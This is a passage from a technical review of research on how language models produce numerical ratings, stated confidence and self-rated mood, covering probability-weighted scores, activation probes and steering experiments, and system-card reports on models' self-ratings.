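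Some of the model's apparent errors are probably errors in the human reference scores. Licht and colleagues picked 60 pairs of immigration answers that Qwen 2.5 72B's weighted scores and the reference scores ranked in opposite orders. Four people judged the pairs without knowing which method had produced which order. A majority agreed with the model on 41 pairs and with the reference on one, and there was no majority for either on the other 18. However, the pairs were extreme cases, and two of the four judges had co-written the paper.

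### When the probabilities are hard to obtain

#### Numbers split over several tokens

Licht and colleagues chose a scale from 1 to 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first token such a model writes is only the first digit of the score, so a "1" could be the start of 1, 15 or 100.

To calculate an exact average, a researcher must feed each possible first digit back into the model and read the probabilities of what follows. For whole numbers from 0 to 100, this takes 11 readings: one after the prompt, one after each digit from 1 to 9, and one after "10" to separate 10 from 100. These readings take little compute on a local machine, but the fees add up on a paid service.

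Following only the first digit the model writes takes less computation, but the resulting average can be well off. In the earlier example of a model that writes digit by digit, 95 had a probability of 40 percent, 85 had 24 percent, and 82 and 88 had 18 percent each. The full average is 89. Greedy decoding writes "8" first, which rules out 95, and the remaining scores average 85. Wang, Zhang and Choi made a similar compromise when a model scored two answers in one reply. They read the second score's probabilities only after the most probable first score, because trying every first score would have been too expensive with a commercial model.

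Splitting numbers into digits does not seem to cause the preference for round numbers. Dai and Wang found that multiples of five dominated the stated confidence of both Qwen models, whose family splits numbers into digits, and Llama 4 models, whose recent predecessors don't.

#### Interfaces that hide probabilities

Even services that show token probabilities may list only the most likely tokens. OpenAI's interface returned the top 20 for GPT-4o. When Licht and colleagues repeated their experiment with that model, the list typically lacked at least one of the nine possible scores for more than 90 percent of the texts.

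A missing score has little effect on the average if its probability is tiny, as it usually is on a nine-point scale when the model is confident. On the 99-point scale, however, the scores on Wang, Zhang and Choi's lists held only 88 to 90 percent of the probability when GPT-4o gave no explanation first. If the listed 88 percent averaged 80 and the missing 12 percent averaged 60, the true average would be 77.6 rather than 80.

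If a service shows no probabilities, researchers can estimate them by repeating the request. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) ran G-Eval 20 times at temperature 1 to do this. For texts A and B above, 20 runs each would estimate the four-point difference with a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is usually enough to tell which text scores higher. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take about 160 runs per text.

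#### Models that reason before answering

When a model explains its reasoning before scoring, its score distribution can become so narrow that there is little to gain from averaging over it. When GPT-4o explained its verdict first, the standard deviation of its score distribution on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale (from about 0.8 to 0.3 points on the 1-to-9 scale). For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.101 to 0.060. The mean's advantage over the mode also shrank, from 4.0 to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 7.1 to 3.1 for Llama. When the mean was used, accuracy was higher without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons that involved scores.

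The variety hasn't necessarily disappeared, because some of it can move into the choice of reasoning:

P(score) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(score | reasoning)

The sum runs over all the explanations the model could write. If half of them always lead to 80 and the other half always lead to 85, the average is 82.5, but reading the probabilities after a single explanation gives either 80 or 85. Estimating the average requires sampling several explanations, which Wang, Zhang and Choi did not try. They used one greedily decoded explanation and one prompt design for each way of asking, so their results may not carry over to recent models that reason at length.

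*TrustJudge* includes one reasoning model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. The model's written scores conflicted with its direct comparisons in 58.75 percent of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary version, and using a G-Eval average reduced this only to 53.63 percent. The paper suggests that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge. If so, better access to its probabilities would not help much.

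## Reading ratings and confidence from activations

Output probabilities can contain distinctions that a written score doesn't show, but the network computes these probabilities only at the end. Its activations could represent a difference between two essays that is lost before the network assigns a probability to each score. Researchers can look for such differences by reading the activations directly.

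*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares written scores with scores taken from inside the model. It first measures how often written scores tie. Twelve judge models scored pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, seeing one answer at a time and scoring each ten times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4's preferences determined which answer in each pair counted as better.

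The scores clustered near the top of the scale. On a ten-point scale, the better answers often got more than 8, and Qwen2.5 72B gave even the worse answers an average between 7 and 8. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored the better answer higher in 50.1 percent of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 42.5 percent. On the ten-point scale, its ties fell to 27.1 percent. For InternLM2.5 20B, ties fell from 69.0 to 33.8 percent. The models could evidently express some differences on the ten-point scale that did not show on the five-point one, though many ties remained.

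### Three alternatives to the written score

The first alternative was the probability-weighted score, which Licht and colleagues had used on political texts. In another, Girrbach and colleagues asked the judge whether an answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. They also trained linear probes on the activations from just before the judge writes its rating. They labelled answers as good or bad and adjusted the probes' weights to give good answers high scores, leaving the judge model unchanged.

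The table gives two averages for each method. The first is the share of pairs in which the better answer got the higher score, over ten collections including RewardBench, JudgeBench and MT-Bench. The second is the correlation between the method's scores and ratings by people or GPT-4, over seven collections. The probes in the table were trained on the same kind of GPT-4 preferences as those used to count ties.

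| Judge model | Written score (1–10) | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.80 / 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.29 | 0.78 / 0.46 | 0.78 / 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.53 | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.52 | not tested |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.66 / 0.36 | failed | failed | 0.73 / 0.40 |

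Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, did not follow the prompts for the two methods marked as failed. For Phi-4, the probe chose the better answer exactly as often as the weighted score did, so on this measure reading the model's activations had no advantage over using its output probabilities.

The probe did better in a ranking test. Twenty-two models answered 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini ranked the answers to each. Phi-4's rank correlation with this ranking was 0.38 for written scores, 0.42 for weighted scores and 0.43 for the probe. For Qwen3 14B, it was 0.40 for written scores and 0.46 for the probe. But part of the probes' success depends on the labels used to train them. When the researchers instead labeled answers from strong models as good and answers from weak models as bad, the correlations fell to 0.33 and 0.37.

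Girrbach and colleagues attribute Qwen3 14B's poor weighted scores to badly calibrated logits and present the probe as a remedy, but the cause may be simpler. Qwen models write 10 as a "1" followed by a "0". If the researchers read only the next token's probabilities, they would have counted the start of a 10 as a 1 and given some of the lowest scores to the best answers. This would explain why Qwen3 32B's weighted scores picked the better answer in only 39 percent of JudgeBench pairs, worse than guessing. Llama 3.3 has a single token for 10, and its weighted scores worked well. If this is the cause, the probe compensated for a mistake in how the scores were read and did not uncover information missing from the output probabilities.

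The written scores may also differ in accuracy from the weighted score and the "yes" probability partly because the prompts differed. The judges wrote detailed feedback before giving a written score, whereas the prompts for the other two measures asked for an immediate answer.

The averages are also safer to rely on than the figures for individual collections. On JudgeBench, Phi-4's probe scores 0.88, its five-point written ratings score 0.81, and its ten-point written ratings score only 0.59, but on UltraFeedback the ten-point ratings score highest of the three. Some rows of the results may list the collections in a different order, which would not change the averages.

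The "yes" probabilities could take any value between 0 and 1, but most were close to one end or the other, so they formed two clusters. Weighted scores covered a narrow range for Llama and Selene and a wider one for Phi-4 and the Qwen models. Rescaling can widen the range of scores but leaves the two clusters in place, although Girrbach and colleagues argue that rescaling real-valued scores solves the crowding. They examined the spread of the "yes" probabilities and the weighted scores, but their main analysis did not test whether the probe scores or the activations were smooth or grouped.

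### What a probe's success shows

A probe that finds the better answer in 80 percent of pairs shows that information about quality can be read from the activations, but the model may not use that information when it writes a score. Because the probe learns from many labelled answers, it may combine signs of length, style and topic into an estimate of quality that the network never computes. A probe trained to tell strong models' answers from weak models' answers could partly be detecting which model wrote each answer.

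Smooth probe scores don't show that the internal state is graded either, because a linear probe returns a continuous number whatever the activations look like. Suppose a network has only three internal levels of quality, −1, 0 and 1, and separately represents the length of an answer. If longer answers in the training data were more often good, the probe might learn this rule:

score = 2 × level + 0.01 × number of words

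For answers of 50 to 350 words, the lowest level produces scores from −1.5 to 1.5, the middle level 0.5 to 3.5, and the highest 2.5 to 5.5. The ranges overlap, so scores can fall anywhere from −1.5 to 5.5 even though the network represents only three levels of quality.

A probe can also make smooth activations look grouped. When it has more weights than training examples, it can usually separate those examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Its scores for them then form two clusters. To find out whether an internal variable is smooth or grouped, researchers must therefore look at the distribution of the probe's scores on examples it wasn't trained on.

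A more direct test for finer distinctions would check whether the probe correctly ranks answers that all received the same written score. Wang, Zhang and Choi did this with weighted scores instead of a probe. Girrbach and colleagues broke ties in the written scores at random and averaged over tied and untied pairs together.

### Where stated confidence is formed

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used steering and other interventions to trace how a model arrives at its stated confidence. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They gave the model trivia questions with its own earlier answers and had it choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10 percent) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100 percent).

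They wanted to know whether the network works out its confidence when asked, or has already stored it. The activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the prompt, a line break followed the answer, and the request for a confidence rating came later. Anything the network computed at the line break was therefore independent of the request. (The prompt did begin by mentioning an answer the model had given before, which might suggest that an evaluation would follow.)

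#### The interventions

To steer the model's confidence, the researchers separately averaged the activations for the 25 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 25 with the lowest, then subtracted one average from the other. All 50 answers were correct, so the two groups did not differ in correctness. Adding the resulting direction at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, after which the model writes its confidence, with the strongest effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

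The researchers then replaced the input representation of the answer with an average over other answers, so the model could no longer use the answer's content. Stated confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations only at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence. Restoring them at the next token recovered none of it.

The line break's activations might hold only the content of the answer, so the researchers also swapped them between questions. When they replaced the activations for a question the model had been confident about with those from a question it had not, its stated confidence fell. Swaps in the other direction raised it. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between questions with similar confidence, which is evidence that the swaps transferred more than the answer's content.

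Finally, they blocked individual connections between tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a confidence from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's access to the line break changed the digit in about 21 percent of cases, with the strongest effect in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed it in about 10 percent of cases, no more than a control did. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed it in about 20 percent of cases, and the effect came earlier, in layers 22 to 28. This order suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

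Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model computes its confidence automatically and stores it before anyone asks for it. They think this is the main route but not the only one, and the modest recovery of 24.3 percent supports that view. With the longer prompt, blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the many tokens between them.

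The main results also held for a scale from 0 to 100 and for Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering had a weaker effect in Qwen. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, restoring and swapping activations at the line break worked, but replacing them with an average had no effect. The researchers could also read confidence from the end of that model's written reasoning, which may have held a second copy of it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that steering stated confidence was most stable at the answer tokens.

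#### What the activations add to token probabilities

Stated confidence seems to reflect more than the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. Kumaran and colleagues summarised those probabilities in six ways, including the average over the answer's tokens and the lowest value, which together accounted for 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the layer 40 activations at the line break accounted for another 38 percent. Steering at the token just before the answer, where the network computes the answer's first word, had no effect on confidence.

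The internal state therefore contains a good deal of information that these probabilities don't. But the 38 percent depends on the probe's setting, and a probe with a different setting accounted for about 75 percent of the variation from activations at the same token. Layer 40 also comes after layers 30 to 36, where blocking the colon's access to the line break had the largest effect. Some of the information the probe reads at layer 40 may therefore arrive too late to influence the stated confidence through that access.

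Despite the extra information, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

Probes could also read confidence at the token after the line break, where steering did nothing. The information was therefore present at that position but had no detectable influence on the answer from there.

The study did not test whether the stored confidence varied continuously or fell into groups. The probes learned to predict the midpoints of ten classes, so their training targets had only ten values. Steering gradually shifted the average confidence over 200 questions, but the average would also shift gradually if the confidence in each answer jumped between classes at a different steering strength.

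In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases. They assumed that this average does not represent medium confidence, arguing that averaging the representations of "brilliant" and "terrible" does not give "mediocre" either. If confidence lay on a smooth straight line in activation space, the average should represent roughly medium confidence. They measured how often the answer changed and how strongly the model favoured its original class, but these measurements cannot show whether the assumption is correct.

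### Confidence and the decision to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a stored confidence is an estimate of whether the answer is correct or reflects something else. A model first answered a question. In a separate request, it stated its confidence in the answer. Later, it had to choose between giving the answer to an imaginary user and abstaining.

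Without reasoning first, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B answered multiple-choice versions of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and harder questions from MMLU-Pro. For comparison, Kumaran took the probability of the chosen option from the output distribution and corrected it using a separate set of questions.

On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 in 292 of 296 valid responses, so these ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.502). When the model chose among ten verbal classes, the AUROC was 0.637. The probability of the chosen option gave an AUROC of 0.800. The sets of valid responses differed, but a gap this large suggests that the model had information about correctness that was missing from its numerical ratings.

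#### Predicting the decision

For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated how well it predicted the later decision and how well it predicted correctness:

gap = AUROC for abstaining − AUROC for correctness

The gap with verbal classes ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 over the eight combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.13. With numbers from 0 to 100, the median was 0.20, excluding the case where Gemma 4 almost always wrote 100. For the option probabilities, the median was only 0.018. Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, showed a similar pattern on four question sets. Their gap for verbal confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16.

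Verbal confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were only an estimate of being right, because the model might abstain whenever that estimate falls below a threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of verbal confidence that a linear fit could predict from the option probabilities. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). He concludes that verbal confidence contains a separate component, a readiness to commit to the answer.

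This conclusion goes further than the test allows. Kumaran expects that if confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would predict neither outcome. But he also describes the model in that case as abstaining when the noisy estimate is low, so the noise would affect the decision too. A model that is wrongly sure of an answer would state high confidence and commit to the answer. The errors in its estimate would then predict its decision but not whether the answer is correct, which is the pattern he found.

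He also points to combinations in which the remainder was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, which pure noise would not produce. Taken together, however, the eight combinations show this tendency only weakly (one-sided p-value of about 0.19). There is good evidence that stated confidence and the decision share an internal source, but it is still unclear whether that source is a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness.

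#### Reading the decision from activations

In Gemma 4, Kumaran recorded the activations just after the model's answer, before the prompt about abstaining. On held-out questions, a probe at layer 38 predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. The two kinds of stated confidence and the option probabilities together scored about 0.12 lower. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only about 0.66. The abstention probe reached 0.68 before the answer, so most of the information appeared once the answer was in the text. In Gemma 3, the abstention probe reached 0.95, while the three confidence measures together reached 0.65. The activations therefore held much more information about whether the model would abstain than its stated confidence did.

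To test whether something like this influences the decision, Kumaran built a steering direction from answers with high and low verbal confidence and removed its overlap with a similar direction for option probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only 15.3 percent of the SimpleQA questions without steering. Steering along the direction for option probabilities also changed the decisions after he removed its overlap with verbal confidence, so more than one internal signal influences them.

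#### Whether the activations form two groups

Of these researchers, only Kumaran checked whether an internal variable varied smoothly or fell into groups. He placed 2,000 SimpleQA trials along the decision probe's direction in Gemma 4 and found two clusters, 3.06 standard deviations apart. The smaller cluster held 15.7 percent of the trials, close to the share on which the model later abstained. He describes the state as nearly categorical. In Gemma 3, the clusters were 2.19 standard deviations apart and again closely matched the model's decisions to answer or abstain.

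These clusters are weaker evidence than they look, because the probe was trained to separate these two decisions. A layer in a model of this size has several thousand activations, more than the number of trials, so if Kumaran plotted the trials the probe was trained on, it could produce two clusters even from activations that vary smoothly. He used held-out predictions for his other probe results but doesn't mention them when describing this analysis. Two bell curves of equal width, 3.06 standard deviations apart, would give an AUROC of about 0.98. The held-out AUROC is lower, at 0.94, which would fit a plot that included training trials.

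There is also a problem with the statistical test. Hartigan's dip measures how far a distribution is from the nearest one with a single hump, and Kumaran reports a dip of 0.13 for Gemma 4. If the larger group, which holds 84.3 percent of the trials, has a single hump, the dip can't be much more than half of the remaining share, or about 0.08. Either the reported dip is wrong or the larger group has several humps. The four answer options might produce these humps, because he recorded the activations immediately after the number of the chosen option. He balanced the options when he built the steering directions, but does not describe doing so for this test.

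The test also concerned a choice between two actions. Kumaran did not examine the distribution along the direction for stated confidence. Separate groups would have to appear there to explain why a model keeps writing 95 or 100.

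## Models rating their own mood

Researchers can check a model's stated confidence against the right answer and its essay score against a human mark. They have no such standard for a model's rating of its own mood, so they can compare the number only with the model's activations. Perez and Long proposed such comparisons in 2023 to validate models' reports about their own welfare. Martorell and Bianchi carried one out in *Don't Ask*, using the kind of probe described in the opening section.

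The researchers studied eight post-trained models: LLaMA models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion, and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a user simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Forty of the topics were meant to bring out a particular mood, and the rest were everyday ones. At every turn, the model rated from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was. The researchers asked for these ratings in a replay of the conversation, so the questions did not carry over into later turns.

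They also built a probe for each of the four states. A high happiness score means only that the model's activations resemble those it produces when told to be happy, and they do not claim that the models feel anything. To check the probes, they steered pairs of answers in opposite directions along each one and had another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, pick the happier or more focused answer. It picked the intended answer in 63 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model and the state, so the probes capture something about tone, but some do so better than others.

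### The written digit and the weighted rating

The eight models gave 32,000 ratings in all. Under greedy decoding, the digits had an entropy of 0.53 to 1.06 bits, compared with 3.32 bits if all ten digits were used equally often. Even at the top of that range, the ratings were only about as varied as an even split between two numbers.

An earlier version of the paper was based mainly on LLaMA 3.2 3B and 40 conversations. The model gave the same focus rating in every conversation from the fourth turn to the tenth, and the same impulsivity rating in every conversation from the first turn to the eighth.

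Martorell and Bianchi therefore relied on the probability-weighted rating, the average that Licht and colleagues used for political texts. In one of their examples, the model wrote 5 but the weighted rating was 5.29.

The weighted rating also correlated more strongly with the probes than the greedy digit did. The correlation was 0.44 rather than 0.35 for the wellbeing probe, and 0.39 rather than 0.28 for the interest probe. Greedy decoding had discarded some information about the activations, so a model writing only one or two different digits is poor evidence that it has only one or two internal levels of wellbeing. However, as with the political texts, the weighted rating can also vary because the model is more or less sure which of two levels applies.

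Across the 32,000 ratings, the weighted ratings were about as spread out as sampled digits, but they depend only on the conversation and the question, whereas sampled digits also vary by chance. In the earlier version, the weighted ratings appeared much more spread out, with an entropy of 3.1 to 3.7 bits compared with 0.68 to 2.1 for sampled digits. That comparison favoured the weighted ratings, which are decimals. Ten digits cannot have an entropy above 3.32 bits, so the researchers must have sorted the decimals into more than ten bins.

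Weighting helps little when the output distribution is narrow. In the earlier version, Gemma 3 4B's weighted wellbeing ratings still clustered around whole numbers, much like Llama 3.3 70B's scores for campaign advertisements.

The study used one wording and one scale, from 0 to 9, for these ratings. The only multiples of five on that scale are 0 and 5, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether models prefer round numbers. They also can't show whether a model that keeps writing the same digit prefers the digit itself or its position on the scale. Changing the scale's limits, as Kim and colleagues did for grading, would help to separate these two explanations.

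### The effect of the question

To find out whether asking for a rating changes the state being rated, Martorell and Bianchi read each probe at the token that opens the model's reply, just before it writes the digit. For comparison, they read it at the token that opens the model's next ordinary reply, with no rating question in the conversation:

displacement = (mean score after the question − mean score at the next reply) / standard deviation at the next reply

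The median absolute shift was 3.1 standard deviations. If the ordinary scores formed a bell curve, a shift that large would move an average conversation past about 99.9% of them.

The first two columns of figures in the table give the mean displacement across the eight models, after the question about the state itself and after a question about length. Positive values mean a shift towards happy, interested, focused or impulsive. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the rating rises when the probe score rises by one. The researchers removed the general trend over the ten turns before calculating this.

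| State | Displacement, mood question | Displacement, length question | Link with probe before the question | Link with probe after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −2.81 | −2.85 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | −5.27 | −5.23 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | −1.10 | −1.44 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | +2.96 | +2.74 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Asking the models about their own mood shifted the probe readings, on average, towards sad, bored, distracted and impulsive. Questions about length, formality or the user's mood had almost exactly the same effect, so the shift does not depend on being asked about feelings.

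Another possible cause is that the probes partly register what kind of reply is coming. To build them, the researchers told the "bored" model to keep its responses minimal and the "impulsive" model to favour quick, immediate action. A request for a single digit also calls for a minimal, immediate reply. Because all six questions in the comparison asked for a rating, the experiment can't distinguish a change of mood, even in the limited sense of the probes, from preparation for a very short answer. Asking people to report an emotion can also change their physiological response to it, according to a 2013 study by Kassam and Mendes that the paper cites.

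The question also made the probe scores more alike across conversations. For the typical combination of model and state, their spread after the question was a fifth of their spread at the next ordinary reply. This could contribute to the clustering even before decoding, because activations that differ less between conversations provide less basis for different ratings. Some narrowing is expected, though, because the same words precede every rating, whereas ordinary replies follow different user messages.

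#### What the rating follows

Ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. Across all 32 combinations of model and state, the probe score from the preceding response accounted for 1.0 percent of the variation in ratings within a conversation, while the probe score after the question accounted for 8.4 percent.

The earlier reading was an average over a whole response, and the later one came from a single token. This mismatch doesn't explain the difference, because a reading from the first token of the preceding response gave links of 0.02 to 0.14, hardly stronger than those from the average. Timing doesn't explain it either. When the researchers asked how the model had felt while writing its last response, the link with the earlier state rose by at most 0.05 and never exceeded 0.11.

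The mood ratings seem to depend on a state that forms once the question is asked, whereas Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B largely computed its confidence before being asked for it. The link with that state is specific to the question, since a probe score taken after the length question predicted the mood ratings much less well (0.07 for wellbeing, compared with 0.33).

Even the correlation measured after the question may overstate how well the model's rating reflects its internal state. The probe is read at the last token before the digit, where the network is already computing its answer. The probe could therefore be detecting the upcoming answer as well as any mood the answer describes.

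Over a whole conversation, the ratings often moved in the opposite direction from the probe readings. From the first turn to the tenth, the average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points, while the wellbeing probe's reading on the model's responses fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Ratings and probe readings also moved in opposite directions for interest and focus. Someone who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the models were becoming happier and more focused, when their responses were drifting slightly the other way.

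The earlier version of *Don't Ask* reached a much more favourable conclusion, presenting the rank correlations between the weighted ratings and the model's state before the question as evidence of introspection. These correlations were 0.40 to 0.76 in LLaMA 3.2 3B. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, they were 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest. In the later version, the corresponding figures for the 8B model are 0.07 and 0.11.

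Removing the trend over turns explains only part of this reversal. Without that correction, the later analysis still finds significant positive links in only 7 of the 32 combinations and significant negative ones in 11. The later version covers more models and conversations and has better controls, so its conclusion deserves more weight. But such a large change between versions of one paper is a good reason for an independent replication.

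### Steering the rating

Correlations don't show whether the activations along a probe's direction influence the rating. To test this, Martorell and Bianchi steered each model towards one end of the direction and then towards the other in 40 of the conversations. Between the two steering conditions, the wellbeing rating changed by an average of 2.1 points in the expected direction, and the other three ratings by 0.9 to 1.0 points. The effect was significant and in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations.

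Results for individual models varied widely. LLaMA 1B's wellbeing rating moved by 5.28 points and Gemma 4B's by 0.04, while Gemma 1B's impulsivity rating moved by 4.62 points in the wrong direction. The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each model and state, so the sizes of these changes are not directly comparable.

Strong steering can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to mood, so the researchers repeated the test in two LLaMA models with 20 random directions of the same length. In the 3B model, steering along the probes for interest, focus and impulsivity moved the matching ratings more than any random direction did, but 7 of the 20 random directions moved the wellbeing rating more than the wellbeing probe did. In the 1B model, only the wellbeing probe had a larger effect than all 20 random directions. For the other states, most random directions had a larger effect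 than the probe.

In LLaMA 3B, the researchers also varied where they steered. The table gives the resulting change in the rating, in points.

| State | Whole replay | Only before the question | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering before the question barely changed the ratings, except for focus, even though it moved the probe scores of the preceding response by 9 to 16 standard deviations. This intervention supports the correlational result. If the model had stored its mood along this direction and retrieved it when asked, such a large change should have altered the rating. Kumaran and colleagues did change stated confidence by steering before the request, so the method can detect a stored value.

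#### Smooth changes and steps

The steering results cannot show whether the rating changes smoothly or in steps, because the researchers tested only three strengths: one negative, zero and one positive. Suppose the average ratings at these strengths are 4, 5 and 6. The rating could rise steadily between them, or it could stay at 4 until halfway to zero, jump to 5, and then jump to 6 halfway to the positive strength.

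Averaging over 400 turns can also hide steps in the ratings, as averaging can in Kumaran and colleagues' steering of stated confidence. The earlier version used five steering strengths instead of three but also reported averages over conversations. A test for steps would have to measure ratings within individual conversations at many closely spaced strengths.

### Whether the number describes the state in the question

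Each rating should follow its own probe most closely. A happiness rating, for example, should follow the happiness probe more closely than the probes for interest, focus and impulsivity. But the rating was most strongly linked to its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and matching ratings with probes at random would give 8. In LLaMA 3B, the focus rating had a link of 0.67 with the happiness probe and 0.43 with the interest probe, but only 0.03 with the focus probe.

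Similarity between the four probes explains little of the links with other states' probes. The similarity between two probes' directions accounted for 3 percent of the variation in those links, and the correlation between their scores accounted for 11 percent. The probe scores were also less correlated with each other than the ratings were. Models that rated themselves happier at a given turn tended to rate themselves more focused too, with a correlation of 0.42, while the matching probe scores correlated at −0.05 before the question and 0.16 after it.

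One explanation is that several of the ratings share a component, such as a general tendency to describe the conversation favourably. Similarly, Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores for different qualities of a summary were nearly interchangeable. A shared component would also fit Martorell and Bianchi's results when they asked the models to rate the user instead. The models' ratings of themselves had links of 0.27 to 0.38 with their ratings of the user, not far below the 0.31 to 0.44 for ratings of "the assistant" in the third person. For focus, the link was stronger with the rating of the user than with the rating of "the assistant".

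A rating that changes so little when the question is about somebody else is weak evidence about the model's own state. Still, the overlap doesn't prove that the models were only rating the conversation, because a cheerful user may well make a model's replies more cheerful, which should raise both ratings.

Among models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, there was little sign that larger ones did better. The link between self-ratings and the model's state before the question did not grow significantly with size in either the LLaMA or the Gemma family, and neither did the self-ratings' tendency to follow the matching probe more closely than the others. Three other measures did improve with size: the question shifted the probe readings less, the four ratings were less correlated with one another, and the gap widened between the self-ratings' link with ratings of "the assistant" and their link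 with ratings of the user.

The researchers also ran all the models with 4-bit weights, a compressed format that allows each stored weight only 16 levels. This compression can shift the small differences in probability that the weighted rating depends on, and the experiment does not show by how much. It does not make the internal states discrete, because the activations are still decimals.

### Self-ratings in Anthropic's system cards

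The main evidence for larger commercial models comes from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers automated interviews about the model's circumstances and emotion probe readings taken during them. According to Martorell and Bianchi, it found at most moderate correlations between the model's numerical ratings of its sentiment and the probe readings. This suggests that the loose connection between ratings and probes extends beyond small open models.

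Mythos 5's responses repeatedly included requests that Anthropic check its self-reports against its internal states rather than take them at face value. This is sound advice, but the requests are also self-reports and don't show how accurate the ratings are.

In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's self-rated sentiment in interviews as among the highest and most consistent of any model it had evaluated. But the model's affect in training, deployment and behavioural tests was neutral to mildly positive, similar to that of earlier models. These results don't contradict each other, because the interviews and the other tests put the model in different situations. In September, Anthropic also described Claude Mythos 5.1's ratings as highly consistent.

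Consistent mood ratings are hard to interpret because they could come from a stable state or from a strong preference for one value. At most turns, LLaMA 3.2 3B gave the same focus rating in all 40 conversations, so those ratings contained no information about how the conversations differed. Post-training could produce the same effect by teaching a model a standard way to answer questions about itself. Distinguishing these explanations would require the probabilities the model assigned to the possible ratings, along with the probe scores for the same answers.

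*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a third-party account, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, rated its condition as mildly negative in 43.2 percent of cases, neutral in 20.9 percent and mildly positive in 33.8 percent. These three neighbouring levels account for 97.9 percent of its ratings. The ratings may be concentrated there because moderate answers were appropriate, and the dip at neutral could come from combining questions about unwelcome circumstances with questions about welcome ones.

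Another third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, *Section 5*, gives correlations of 0.18 to 0.46 between emotion probes and a separate judge model's scores for the emotion expressed in Mythos Preview's answers. Because the judge produced these scores, they can't show whether Mythos Preview's ratings of its own mood correlated with its activations.

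## How networks encode numbers

A model that gives an essay 85 needs an internal code for the number as well as an estimate of the essay's quality. If its code for numbers had only a few well-separated positions, such as 80, 85, 90 and 95, ratings could cluster there even when the quality estimate was finely graded. Researchers have found discrete structure in how networks encode numbers, but most of it is not of this kind.

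### A circle for each digit

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) starts from the mistakes that models make in arithmetic. Levy and Geva had Llama 3 8B solve 5,000 addition problems, each with seven numbers and a total below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers differed from the correct sum by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, such as 823 or 633 instead of 833. A network that added quantities with a little noise would instead give nearby answers such as 831 or 834. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the errors affected a single digit.

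This pattern suggested that the network handles each digit separately. To test the idea, Levy and Geva trained probes that place a digit t on a circle:

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

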